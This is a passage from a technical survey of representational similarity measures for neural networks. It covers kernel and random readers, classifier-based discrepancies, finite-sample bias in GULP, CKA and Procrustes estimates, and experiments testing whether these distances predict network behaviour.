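All the readers so far form weighted sums of units, with weights set by a squared-error fit. Many downstream systems can compute more than weighted sums. In the running example, multiplying p and q entry by entry gives r, so a reader that can multiply two units can compute r from representation 1, even though no linear readout of that representation can predict any part of r. The same reader can recover shape from representation 3 by multiplying p and r.

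### Kernel readers

A kernel reader expands each activation vector x into a longer list of features τ(x), such as the products of pairs of units, and then fits a ridge regression to the expanded list. The list can be infinitely long, because the fit needs only the inner products k(x, x′) = τ(x)ᵀτ(x′). The function k is the kernel, and a common choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h))

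where the bandwidth h sets how close two activation vectors must be for the reader to treat them alike.

Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur define their Uniform Kernel Prober (UKP) as GULP with kernel ridge regression in place of the linear kind. Let T_X be the Gram matrix, the table of kernel values for every pair of inputs. The prediction matrix is

K_X = T_X(T_X + MλI)⁻¹

and the distance is again ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F. With the linear kernel xᵀx′, T_X is XXᵀ, and the formula gives GULP for normalised representations. Boix-Adserà and colleagues had already derived the kernel version in an appendix in 2022. It shares the gap between GULP's definition and its formula, and also GULP's bound on the difference between the two readouts' errors.

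With h = 1 and λ = 0.1, the Gaussian reader recovers 79% of colour, 35% of shape and 27% of r from representation 1, and 79% of colour, 27% of shape and 35% of r from representation 3. The squared distance between these representations is therefore 0.01, compared with 0.50 for the linear reader. The squared distance between representations 1 and 2 is slightly larger for the Gaussian reader than for the linear reader (0.40 compared with 0.32), because multiplying units does not even out the strengths of colour and shape.

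Using a Gaussian kernel takes more computation. Its feature list is infinite, so the comparison can't be computed from small covariance matrices. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur note that, for M images, approximating the kernel with D features reduces the number of operations from the order of M³ to MD² + D³. With 10,000 images and 500 features, that is about 2.6 billion operations instead of a trillion.

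A transformation that leaves every kernel value unchanged also leaves UKP unchanged. The Gaussian kernel depends only on distances between activation vectors, so rotations, reflections and shifts don't affect UKP. Uniform rescaling does affect it, unless h changes too. The Laplace kernel in the same paper uses the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, which most rotations alter, so it suits a reader for which single units matter. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur also state a converse, that any transformation outside the kernel's invariances must change the distance. This cannot hold in general, because if two identical representations undergo the same transformation, their distance is zero before and after. They are right that the distance is zero exactly when the two networks' kernel values agree.

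The UKP paper recommends the Gaussian kernel for tasks in which rotating an image should not change the prediction, but this confuses rotating the image with rotating its activation vector. The kernel is invariant to rotations of activation vectors. How rotating an image changes the activations depends on the network, and no property of the kernel cancels that change. The linear kernel is also invariant to rotations of activation vectors, so this invariance is not an advantage of UKP over GULP. To find out whether networks respond alike to rotated images, a researcher would have to include rotated images among the inputs.

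Their main experiment tested whether UKP predicts how much kernel readouts differ on particular tasks. They trained 50 fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with one to ten layers and 200 to 900 units per layer, and estimated the distances between final hidden layers from 5,000 test images. For each of ten tasks, they gave 5,000 images random Gaussian labels, fitted a Gaussian-kernel readout to each network and measured the squared differences between the readouts' predictions on test images. With a bandwidth of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, UKP ranked the pairs of networks in much the same order as these differences did, and the match was closest when UKP and the readout used the same λ. The correlation is described as high in the main text but moderate in the appendix. GULP's results varied with its λ, and CCA and linear CKA did clearly worse.

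However, CKA with a Gaussian kernel did about as well as UKP, so the improvement seems to come from the right kernel rather than the ridge penalty. At a bandwidth of 1, no measure gave consistent results. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur suggest that more images might help. Until someone tries this, the experiment supports UKP only for a reader whose kernel and bandwidth are known.

They also compared 35 pretrained image classifiers on 3,000 photographs from ImageNet. They found that UKP grouped the ResNets with the related RegNets, apart from smaller designs such as MobileNets, and judged the separation clearer than with GULP or CKA. This is weaker evidence, because networks of one design could cluster for reasons unrelated to any downstream task.

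### Random readers

Schütt (2024), in *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations*, does without targets altogether. Each weight of a linear readout is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance τ². The outputs y = Xw for the M inputs are then jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariance is

E[yyᵀ] = X E[wwᵀ] Xᵀ = τ²XXᵀ

A zero-mean Gaussian is determined by its covariance, so a representation affects its random readouts only through the inner products between activation vectors. Rotating the representation therefore has no effect. Schütt also fixes the average variance of the outputs at 1, so uniform rescaling has no effect either. Adding a constant to a unit's activations still counts as a difference unless one centres the data first.

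The distance between two representations is the distance between their output distributions. Suppose someone picks one of two networks by tossing a coin, draws a random readout from it, and shows an observer the outputs for all M inputs. The observer's best guess about which network was picked is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average number of bits the outputs provide about which network was picked, and its square root, like TV, obeys the triangle inequality. Neither quantity has a general closed form, so Schütt estimates them from 10,000 draws per distribution.

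Without noise the guess is often too easy. Every readout from representation 1 is a mixture of colour and shape, and every readout from representation 3 is a mixture of colour and r, so one set of outputs settles the matter and TV is 1. The same would happen with most pairs of real layers that have fewer units than there are images. Schütt therefore adds independent noise to each output. For a centred representation with a total variance of 1, the covariance becomes

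S_X = (1 − a)XXᵀ + aI

where a is the noise's share of the output variance. Noise hides weak features first:

| Noise share a | TV, 1 and 2 | TV, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The two pairs change order at a = 0.054, much as they do for ridge regression when λ increases.

Extra images also make the guess easier, so at a fixed a all distances drift towards 1. To offset this, Schütt lets the ratio of noise to signal grow in proportion to the number of images, with a/(1 − a) = M/100. The rule looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning for the ridge reader. Setting λ = a/((1 − a)M) gives

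K_X = I − aS_X⁻¹

so Schütt's rule amounts to keeping λ at 0.01 however many images there are.

GULP and Schütt's distances use the same Gaussian model at different stages. GULP fits a linear readout from each representation to the same labels and measures how far their predictions differ. Schütt's distances compare the outputs that each representation makes likely before fitting to any labels. For centred and normalised representations, both are zero in exactly the same cases.

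Total variation (TV) and GULP behave differently when representations are far apart, because TV barely increases once an observer is nearly certain which representation they are seeing. Suppose two networks each spread their variance evenly over 100 features and share none of them. With 1,000 images and Schütt's noise rule, TV is above 0.99. If the networks share half their features, TV is still about 0.98, while the squared GULP at the matching λ falls from 50 to 25. TV is therefore better at detecting a difference than at comparing the sizes of large ones. It also doesn't identify a task on which the fitted readouts would disagree.

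Schütt tested the distances on networks trained on ImageNet, using photographs from another collection. With 200 photographs, neighbouring layers of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer were close together. The transformer's layers fell into three groups separated by larger distances, although all its blocks have the same internal design. A second analysis compared 25 layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 100 random sets of 100 photographs. The total variation and Jensen–Shannon distances had a correlation of 0.9998, so the choice between them hardly matters. The arccosine of CKA followed them fairly closely but gave smaller distances.

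The new distances varied somewhat less than CKA from one set of photographs to another, with a median standard deviation of 0.009 for total variation distance and 0.016 for CKA. Schütt warns against reading much into such figures, because the variation depends on the average size of the distance. None of these analyses tests whether the distances predict how a downstream system would behave.

In a later conference abstract with the same title, Schütt (2025) adds a directed comparison, which treats one representation as a readout from the other and calculates the likelihood of obtaining it. Schütt also applies the methods to brain scans and reports that the methods broadly agree with existing measures but treat fewer representations as equivalent.

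### Classifiers

Many downstream tasks require a category and not a number. Logistic regression handles two categories, labelled 0 and 1, by converting a weighted sum t into a probability s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). It minimises the average of −log(probability given to the correct label) plus a penalty λ‖w‖², and the best weights satisfy

Xᵀ(z − s(Xw))/M = 2λw

Ridge regression has Xw where this equation has s(Xw), so it can be solved directly for w. Here w also appears inside the nonlinear function s and can't be isolated, so a computer has to find the weights iteratively, separately for each target. There is no prediction matrix K, so the average over all tasks does not reduce to a trace. The squared penalty still makes the comparison invariant to rotations.

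Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested whether ordinary GULP could substitute for a logistic version. They randomly labeled images 0 or 1, fitted logistic regressions to the representations of pretrained ImageNet networks, and evaluated them on 3,000 test samples in each of ten trials. GULP captured the differences between networks no better than existing measures did. Nothing learned from random labels applies to new images, so the experiment reveals little about real categories, but it does show that a guarantee for ridge readouts need not be useful for other kinds of readout.

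The running example suggests one reason. With λ = 0.1, GULP counts the gap between the ridge predictions of colour from representations 1 and 2 (0.9·p and 0.5·p), but a classifier that outputs only the more likely colour gives the same answer from both. Near the boundary between two categories, however, even a tiny gap in the prediction can change the answer.

Another option is to fit the classifiers directly instead of using the formula. Feng, Zhai and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Transferred Discrepancy*, two years before GULP. For a labelled task, they train an output layer on each representation and average a measure of how much the outputs differ. The output layer can be any type of classifier, trained with any loss. For a set of tasks, they take the largest of these averages. The method requires two fits per task, and the result applies only to the tasks in the set.

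For least squares readouts, the transferred discrepancy is (1/M)‖(K_X − K_Y)z‖², the mean squared gap from earlier sections. Feng and colleagues also prove that, for two networks with N independent units each, its average over a certain set of random tasks is

(2N/(N + 2))(1 − the mean squared CCA score)

so they had derived CCA as an average over readout tasks four years before Harvey and colleagues.

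The worst case is harder to interpret. Each task in the set is the sum of two readable patterns, one from each network, each with length at most 1 in suitable units. As the number of inputs grows, the largest discrepancy approaches the maximum of 2(1 − ρ)(1 + ρ)² over the canonical correlations ρ. This expression rises from 2 at ρ = 0 to 2.37 at ρ = 1/3, then falls to 0 at ρ = 1. By this measure, slightly correlated networks can be further apart than unrelated ones, because the sum of two correlated patterns is longer than the sum of two uncorrelated ones, which makes the predictions larger too. Dividing by the squared length of the sum leaves 1 − ρ², which falls steadily as ρ rises.

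Feng and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights made noticeably different downstream predictions. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) brought the predictions closer together when it improved generalisation, but not when it harmed generalisation. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that better training produces more consistent features. Some of the effect may follow from accuracy alone, because two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of inputs.

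*Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of held-out inputs on which two separately fitted classifiers choose different classes. If each choice is a row with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, every disagreement adds 2 to the squared distance between the two tables of choices, so the share equals that squared distance divided by twice the number of inputs. The share obeys the triangle inequality without a square root, because two classifiers that disagree on an input cannot both agree with a third on that input. These results apply to classifiers that are already fitted, and retraining them on other examples could change the share.

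Counting classes ignores how confident each classifier was. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* keeps this information by comparing logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. It proves that the distance between two models' logits limits how far their representations are from being linearly related. GULP's guarantee goes in the opposite direction, from representations to outputs.

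### A reader that can compute any function

The most flexible readout has no restrictions. If a network gives every input its own activation vector, this readout can map each vector to the correct answer, so it predicts every target perfectly. All such networks are therefore equivalent under this comparison, including untrained ones, and so are the raw pixels. Two networks can differ only if at least one gives two inputs the same activation vector, since no readout can then tell those inputs apart.

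UKP with a Gaussian kernel approaches this limit as λ falls to zero. The Gaussian Gram matrix has an inverse whenever all the activation vectors are distinct, so K_X approaches the identity for every such network. In the running example, with h = 1, the squared distances are:

| Ridge reader | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Linear, λ = 0.001 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |
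| Gaussian kernel, λ = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian kernel, λ = 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

A network with a single unit carrying p gives the red square and the red circle the same activation, and its squared distance from each of the three representations approaches 2.

Shrinking the bandwidth has a similar effect at any λ. The kernel similarity between different inputs falls toward zero, so the Gram matrix approaches the identity for every network with distinct activation vectors, and the distances between these networks vanish. With least squares, this happens only when a layer has about as many independent units as there are inputs, but with a Gaussian kernel it can happen with a single unit. Any difference that a Gaussian-kernel reader finds between such networks is therefore due to the limits set by the penalty and the bandwidth, which make some functions of the activations harder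 to compute than others.

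## Estimating the distance from a finite sample

The four inputs in the running example are the whole population, so the distances are exact. In practice, a researcher computes the distance from a sample of M inputs, and the result can be badly wrong when M is small relative to the number of units.

In the worst case, each layer has M − 1 independent units for M images (for example, 999 units for 1,000 images). Least squares (λ = 0) then fits every centred target exactly from either network, so the distance is zero. Kornblith and colleagues' objection to invariance under invertible linear maps is based on this case.

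### Unrelated networks that look alike

A milder form of the problem appears well before that point. Suppose two networks have k units each, and all the activations are independent Gaussian noise. The networks share nothing, so their true mean squared CCA score is zero. In a sample, K_X is a projection onto k of the M − 1 available dimensions. Gaussian noise favours no direction, so on average K_X captures a fraction k/(M − 1) of any centred pattern, including the k patterns that the other network can produce. Therefore

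E[Tr(K_X K_Y)] = k²/(M − 1)

and dividing by k gives an expected score of k/(M − 1). For 512 units, this is 0.51 with 1,000 inputs and 0.05 with 10,000. The true squared GULP distance at λ = 0 is 2k = 1,024, but the expected estimate is 499 with 1,000 inputs and 972 with 10,000.

A similar formula holds for any data and any penalty if we shuffle one network's inputs, so that its activations for one image are paired with the other network's activations for another. Averaging K_X over every possible order leaves a matrix with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Its rows still sum to zero and its trace is unchanged, which determines both values. The average overlap after shuffling is exactly

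Tr(K_X) Tr(K_Y)/(M − 1)

In the running example with λ = 0.1, this is 1.4²/3 ≈ 0.65, compared with an overlap of 0.9 between representations 1 and 2 in their true order.

The formula also shows why a ridge penalty helps. For a representation with total variance 1, Tr(K_X) cannot exceed 1/λ, because v/(v + λ) is at most v/λ. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 inputs, the average overlap after shuffling is therefore at most about 1, however wide the layers are. Without a penalty, it is 26 for two layers of 512 units.

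### What GULP's convergence theorem guarantees

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the estimate of squared GULP converges to the true value. Let k and l be the widths of the two layers, and suppose that no normalised activation vector has a squared length above 1. For λ between 0 and 1, the error is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

λ⁻³ √(log((k + l)/δ)/M)

The error bound halves when M quadruples. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur give the same rate for the kernel version.

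The factor λ⁻³ makes the bound useless at realistic sample sizes. With two layers of 512 units, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and M = 10,000, the square root is 0.032 and λ⁻³ is a million, so the bound is about 31,500 times the constant. Squared GULP cannot exceed 50 at this λ, because (v + λ)² is at least 4vλ, so each squared eigenvalue v²/(v + λ)² is at most v/(4λ), and these sum to at most 1/(4λ) = 25 for each network. Even with a constant of 1, reducing the bound to 1 would take about ten trillion inputs, and the constants in the proof are larger.

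The bound is so loose because the proof assumes the worst case at each step. An error in the estimated covariance matrix can grow by a factor of 1/λ² when the matrix is inverted, and the kernel values it affects can be as large as 1/λ. The condition that no squared length exceeds 1 is also very restrictive. Normalisation already sets the average squared length to 1, so every squared length must equal 1. A lemma in the appendix allows squared lengths up to B, but the bound then grows in proportion to B³.

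The experiments are more encouraging. Boix-Adserà and colleagues computed GULP between ImageNet networks on increasing numbers of images, and the estimates converged towards those from 10,000 images. With at least 2,000 images, two estimates from independent samples had an average relative error below 2%. This error is the difference between the two estimates divided by their sum, so 2% corresponds to a difference of 4% of their mean. The researchers left out λ = 0 for samples of up to 2,000 images because of numerical precision problems.

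They conclude that the estimator is close to unbiased, but these tests cannot fully establish that, because estimates from two samples of the same size have the same bias, and the estimate from 10,000 images also has some bias. In the Gaussian example at λ = 0, two samples of 2,000 inputs would typically give squared distances within about 0.1% of each other, yet both would be 26% too low. The curves are better evidence at moderate λ, where the bias is smaller.

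### Readers with few labels

Even a perfect estimate of GULP leaves out the errors of a readout trained on a few noisy labels, and these errors can be large. Suppose a readout is fitted by least squares to n labelled examples from a layer of k Gaussian units, and the labels are a linear function of the activations plus noise of variance 1. Fitting adds an expected squared error of k/(n − k − 1) on a new input, which is 1.05 for 512 units and 1,000 labels. Two readouts of the same network, each fitted to its own 1,000 examples, would therefore make predictions with a mean squared difference of 2.1, although the GULP distance from a network to itself is zero. With 10,000 labels each, the difference falls to 0.11.

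Testing the readouts on new inputs brings some of this error into the comparison. Boix-Adserà and colleagues fitted readouts to random Gaussian labels on 5,000 images, then compared the predictions on 3,000 other images. Multiplying the mean squared gap on new images by the number of training images gives another estimate of squared GULP. The table compares the two estimates for the unrelated Gaussian networks, each with 512 units of equal variance.

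| λ | True squared GULP | 1,000 inputs, same inputs | 1,000 inputs, new inputs | 10,000 inputs, same inputs | 10,000 inputs, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 499 | about 2,100 | 972 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 27.3 | 20.5 | 24.1 | 26.5 | 27.0 |

The second row uses the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the spread of sample variances for pure noise. At λ = 0, the estimate on the same inputs is too low because both readouts fit much of the same random labelling. The estimate on new inputs is too high because some directions look weaker in the sample than they are, and least squares gives them weights that are too large. At λ = 0.01, both estimates are too low, so the true value need not lie between them. A wide gap between the estimates is still a sign that the sample is too small.

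### Correcting CKA for few inputs

CKA involves no matrix inversion, but it has a similar bias. Applying the shuffling formula to its prediction matrices gives an average score after shuffling of

√(R_X R_Y)/(M − 1)

where R_X and R_Y are the participation ratios of the two representations in the sample. Neither can exceed M − 1. Wide layers of noise come close to that limit, so their CKA is close to 1.

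Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with a fixed random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, which they compared with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 units. For independent noise they cite the approximation

CKA ≈ √(k/(k + M + 1) · l/(l + M + 1))

The score is 0.07 when the second matrix has 10 units, 0.50 when it has 1,024, and 0.71 when it has 250,000. It approaches 1 only if both matrices have many more than M units.

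Much of this bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables of inner products. A diagonal entry is the squared length of one activation vector, so multiplying the matching entries of two networks always gives a positive number, even if the networks are unrelated. The debiased version of CKA sets both diagonals to zero and replaces every other entry a_ij with

a_ij − (sum of row i + sum of column j)/(M − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((M − 1)(M − 2))

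It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as before. The result can be negative, and it is close to zero on average for unrelated networks.

The correction changed the conclusions when Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people viewing 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the true order of the images than for a shuffled order. Debiased CKA was near zero after shuffling. With the true order, its scores were small but matched early visual areas with early layers and later areas with later layers, in line with previous findings. Debiased CKA showed no alignment between the classifiers and magnetic recordings of brain activity.

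Ordinary CKA was also lower for shuffled brain data than for random numbers. Murphy and colleagues suggest that CKA responds partly to structure typical of brain recordings. A simpler explanation, based on the formula for shuffled data, is that brain recordings concentrate their variance in fewer directions than noise does, so they have a lower participation ratio and a lower score after shuffling.

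Zeroing the diagonal would not correct GULP's estimate in the same way. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 inputs and λ = 0, using the true covariance matrices would give an expected squared distance of 1,025, which is almost exactly right even with the diagonal included. The value drops to 499 because the covariances are estimated on the same inputs.

### Sparse units and shape distances

Neuroscientists usually record only some of the neurons in a population, which biases CKA in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that even the version corrected for few inputs underestimates the similarity of the full populations. If every neuron has the same variance, the expected score is approximately the true CKA divided by

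√((1 + (R_X − 1)/k)(1 + (R_Y − 1)/l))

where k and l are the numbers of recorded neurons, and R_X and R_Y are now the participation ratios of the full populations. Two perfectly aligned populations with a participation ratio of 300 would score only 0.40 if a researcher recorded 200 neurons from each. Higher-dimensional populations lose more, so they can look less aligned simply because they are higher-dimensional.

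The error arises when CKA is normalised by comparing each population with itself, because this pairs each recorded neuron with itself. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that leaves out the terms that pair a neuron or an input with itself. It recovered a CKA close to 1 in simulations of perfectly aligned populations, even with few neurons. A small bias remains because the score is a ratio of estimates, and the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased.

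Whether to make this correction depends on what is reading the representation. A downstream brain area may receive signals from many neurons that the electrodes missed, so the full population is the right target. A linear probe on an artificial network normally has access to the whole layer, so there are no missing units to correct for.

Procrustes distance estimated from few inputs is usually too small, because the best rotation partly fits chance patterns in the sample. For k units and M inputs, *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* proves an upper bound on the error per unit that grows roughly as k/√M, and constructs a case where the error is proportional to √(k/M). Doubling the number of units may therefore require two to four times as many inputs for the same accuracy.

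The paper also gives an estimator that avoids most of this bias. The part of the distance that is hard to estimate is a sum of square roots of eigenvalues. The estimator replaces the square root with a polynomial, whose terms are easier to estimate without bias. The user sets a limit on the bias, and a stricter limit makes the estimate more variable.

In recordings from mouse visual cortex, the standard estimate was too high when the true similarity was zero, while the new one was about right. When the true similarity was 1, the standard estimate was closer. Even with the bias removed, the estimate can be very uncertain. For two groups of 40 neurons from the same recording, the new method's confidence intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 with 400 images, and narrowed to roughly 0.25 to 0.75 with about 2,800.

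### Checking a computed distance

A sensible first check is to recompute the distance on random subsets of the inputs of different sizes, keeping λ fixed because it describes the reader, not the sample. If the distance is still changing at the largest M, the sample is too small. For unrelated networks at λ = 0, the bias is proportional to 1/(M − 1), so one can extrapolate to the true value. In the Gaussian example, the expected squared distance is 919 with 5,000 inputs and 972 with 10,000. Doubling the second and subtracting the first gives the true value of 1,024 when the unrounded figures are used. Resampling with replacement is less suitable because each resample contains only about 63% of the original inputs, which makes the bias worse.

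The next step is to shuffle one network's inputs and compute the distance again. The formula gives the average overlap, but repeating the shuffle also shows how much the distance varies by chance. If the real distance is no smaller than the shuffled ones, the data give no evidence that the networks respond alike to the same inputs. Shuffling is a better control than random numbers because it keeps each network's spread of variances. Shuffling only within categories can show whether the networks' responses match for individual images or only by category.

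Comparing predictions on held-out inputs shows how much of the agreement depends on the inputs used for fitting. If the readout will be trained on 500 labels in practice, training both readouts on many different sets of 500 also shows how much its predictions depend on which examples it receives. Real labels are better than random ones for this test.

Sweeping λ shows which features the result depends on. A difference that appears only at very small λ comes from weak directions, which are the hardest to estimate. Such a difference can still be real, since the ranking of the pairs in the running example depends on λ even without sampling error. Repeating the sweep at several values of M can distinguish sampling error from an effect of the reader, because a change of ranking caused by the reader persists as M grows.

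None of these checks covers variation from training. To measure that, one has to train several copies of each design from different random seeds, as Boix-Adserà and colleagues did with four copies of each digit-recognition network and 16 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-18. If two designs are no further apart than two copies of the same design, the distance between them is weak evidence that design affects the representations. The spread should be calculated across networks, not pairs, because pairs that share a network are not independent. With 16 networks there are 120 pairs, and each network appears in 15 of them.

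## Checking the measure against what networks do

GULP limits how far two ridge readouts can differ, but people who compare networks often care about behaviour that this limit does not cover, such as a classifier's mistakes on unusual inputs. Only experiments can show whether a distance predicts such behaviour. A typical experiment measures how differently the two networks in each of many pairs behave, then computes the rank correlation between this difference and the distance. The correlation is 1 if the two quantities order the pairs identically, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

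Even a good measure will rarely reach 1. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. The reverse does not hold, because networks can produce the same outputs from different representations. Almudévar and Ortega found this asymmetry in their vision models. As the match between two representations became nearly perfect, the probability that the networks kept more than 95% of their accuracy after exchanging layers approached 1. But they often did so even when their representations matched poorly. A measure will therefore score badly in such experiments if it detects real differences that don't affect outputs.

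### Random labels and real labels

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and estimated the distances from 10,000 images. They gave another 5,000 images random Gaussian labels, fitted a ridge readout to each network, and measured the mean squared gap between the readouts' predictions on 3,000 test images. They then correlated the gaps for all 666 pairs of networks with each distance and averaged the results over ten trials. For every penalty λ they tried, GULP with the same λ predicted the gap best, ahead of CKA, CCA and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of a representation.

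This result largely follows from GULP's definition. Independent Gaussian labels are white-noise targets, and squared GULP is proportional to the average gap over such targets. Apart from sampling error, the average gap must therefore rank the pairs exactly as GULP with the matching λ does.

The experiment confirms that the samples were large enough and that one random labelling gives a gap reasonably close to the average. The second result depends on how many directions the networks differ along. If two networks differ equally along R directions, the squared gap on a single Gaussian target has a standard deviation of √(2/R) times its mean, which is 10% for 200 directions but 100% for two. The experiment cannot show whether real tasks resemble random ones.

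An appendix to the GULP paper reports a better test, in which the readouts predict the age of the person in a photograph. The networks, sample sizes and ridge readouts were the same, but the test had only one trial because the labels were fixed. For readouts with λ = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁶, GULP with the matching λ predicted the gaps far better than the older measures. For readouts with λ = 10⁻² and λ = 10⁻⁴, GULP at 10⁻² did about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance.

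The best λ for GULP was close to the readout's λ but not always equal to it. A likely reason is that age depends mostly on fairly strong features. At λ = 10⁻⁴, GULP also counts disagreements along many weak directions that have little to do with age, and a higher λ gives them less weight. This is evidence for GULP, though it comes from one target and from ridge readouts. With logistic readouts, GULP had no advantage even on random labels.

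The running example shows that an average over all targets can mislead about a particular target, even when it uses the right readout. The table gives the gaps between ridge predictions at λ = 0.1, along with GULP at the same λ.

| Pair | Gap on colour | Gap on shape | GULP | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representations 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Representations 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
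| Representations 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

On shape, the rank correlation with the gap is 1 for GULP and 0.5 for CKA. On colour, it is 0 for GULP and 0.87 for CKA. CKA does better on colour, although it assumes the wrong penalty, because it depends mostly on strong features and colour is the strong feature in two of the three representations. If an experiment uses only one or two tasks, which measure does better may depend on the tasks chosen.

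### Clusters and training curves

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also checked whether GULP groups networks of similar design. Every measure they tried separated the ResNets, a large family of image classifiers, from two newer families, EfficientNets and ConvNeXts. GULP at λ = 1 separated them most clearly. They measured each family's compactness by dividing the root-mean-square distance between all the networks by the root-mean-square distance within the family. By this ratio, the older measures performed about as well as GULP at λ = 10⁻².

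These clusters are weak evidence about behaviour. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained networks with random weights, the three families again formed separate clusters under CKA, Procrustes distance and GULP. Untrained networks have not learned to classify anything, so a shared skill cannot explain their clusters. Similar clusters appeared when the trained networks received handwritten digits or faces instead of ImageNet photographs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues conclude that GULP does not depend strongly on the inputs. Alternatively, each design may produce activations with a recognisable pattern whatever the input.

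*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) treats the separation of models by design and training method as a natural benchmark for similarity measures. This benchmark suits a researcher who wants to identify what kind of network produced some activations. It is less useful to someone who wants to replace one network with another, since two networks of different designs may serve equally well.

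Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained 16 copies of ResNet-18 from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They tracked the average distance between copies over 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The GULP distance with a large λ fell smoothly. They interpret this as a sign that GULP with a large λ captures intrinsic properties of the representations rather than accidents of the starting weights. The other measures changed little or briefly rose, while GULP with a small λ emphasized differences between the copies midway through training.

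But the distance at large λ can also fall without any growth in agreement. If training spreads the variance over more directions, the penalty shrinks both networks' predictions towards zero, which reduces the distance between them. Plotting the normalised ridge-CCA score alongside GULP would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Sensitivity and specificity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) judged measures by how well they respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that do not (specificity). Most of the experiments used BERT, a language model that converts each sentence into activation vectors.

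The specificity test compared layers of BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA gave more sensible results, with the other model's layer 7 closer than layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance fell in between, distinguishing layers only when they were four or five apart.

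To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether a film review was positive. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded the distance between networks trained from different random starting points. PWCCA reached this threshold after they had deleted about 55% of the components, when accuracy had dropped from 80% to 75%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. CKA reached it at 97%, with accuracy at 63%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

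CKA's failure is consistent with interpreting it as an average over readouts that are penalized for large weights. If v is the variance along a component, the CKA between a representation and its truncated copy is the square root of the share of Σv² that remains. Suppose the largest component has 80% of the variance and twenty others have 1% each. Deleting all twenty lowers CKA only to 0.998, while the cosine of the Procrustes angle falls to 0.89. A classifier with enough labels can use those small components, so CKA describes a different kind of readout from the one in the experiment.

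Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with rank correlations. They took the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference, and correlated the other representations' distances from it with their differences in accuracy.

| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point and layer of BERT | Linear probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
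| Starting point and layer of BERT | Linear probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting point and deleted components | Linear probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
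| Random seed of an image classifier | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes distance was never far behind the leader, which is the main reason for its good reputation. The row on misleading sentence pairs covers 100 BERT models that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary pairs, but on pairs designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The researchers computed the distances on ordinary pairs only, so the representations of those pairs already contained some sign of how the models would fail on the misleading ones. The last three rows limit this finding, since no measure did much better than chance there.

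Differences in accuracy are a crude standard, because two networks can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. To address a version of this problem, Ding and colleagues chose the most accurate network as the reference, because a poor network may be further from other poor networks, which go wrong in different ways, than from good ones.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues used GULP to repeat the correlation tests on BERT models, except the test with deleted components. They did not repeat the tests on image classifiers. When the layer and starting point varied, GULP with a large λ correlated more strongly with accuracy than any other measure, including CKA. On the misleading sentence pairs, with 50 of the 100 models, GULP with a small λ was among the best measures, along with CCA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance. On antonyms and numerical reasoning, no measure showed a large correlation, though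 GULP's was statistically significant for λ above 10⁻².

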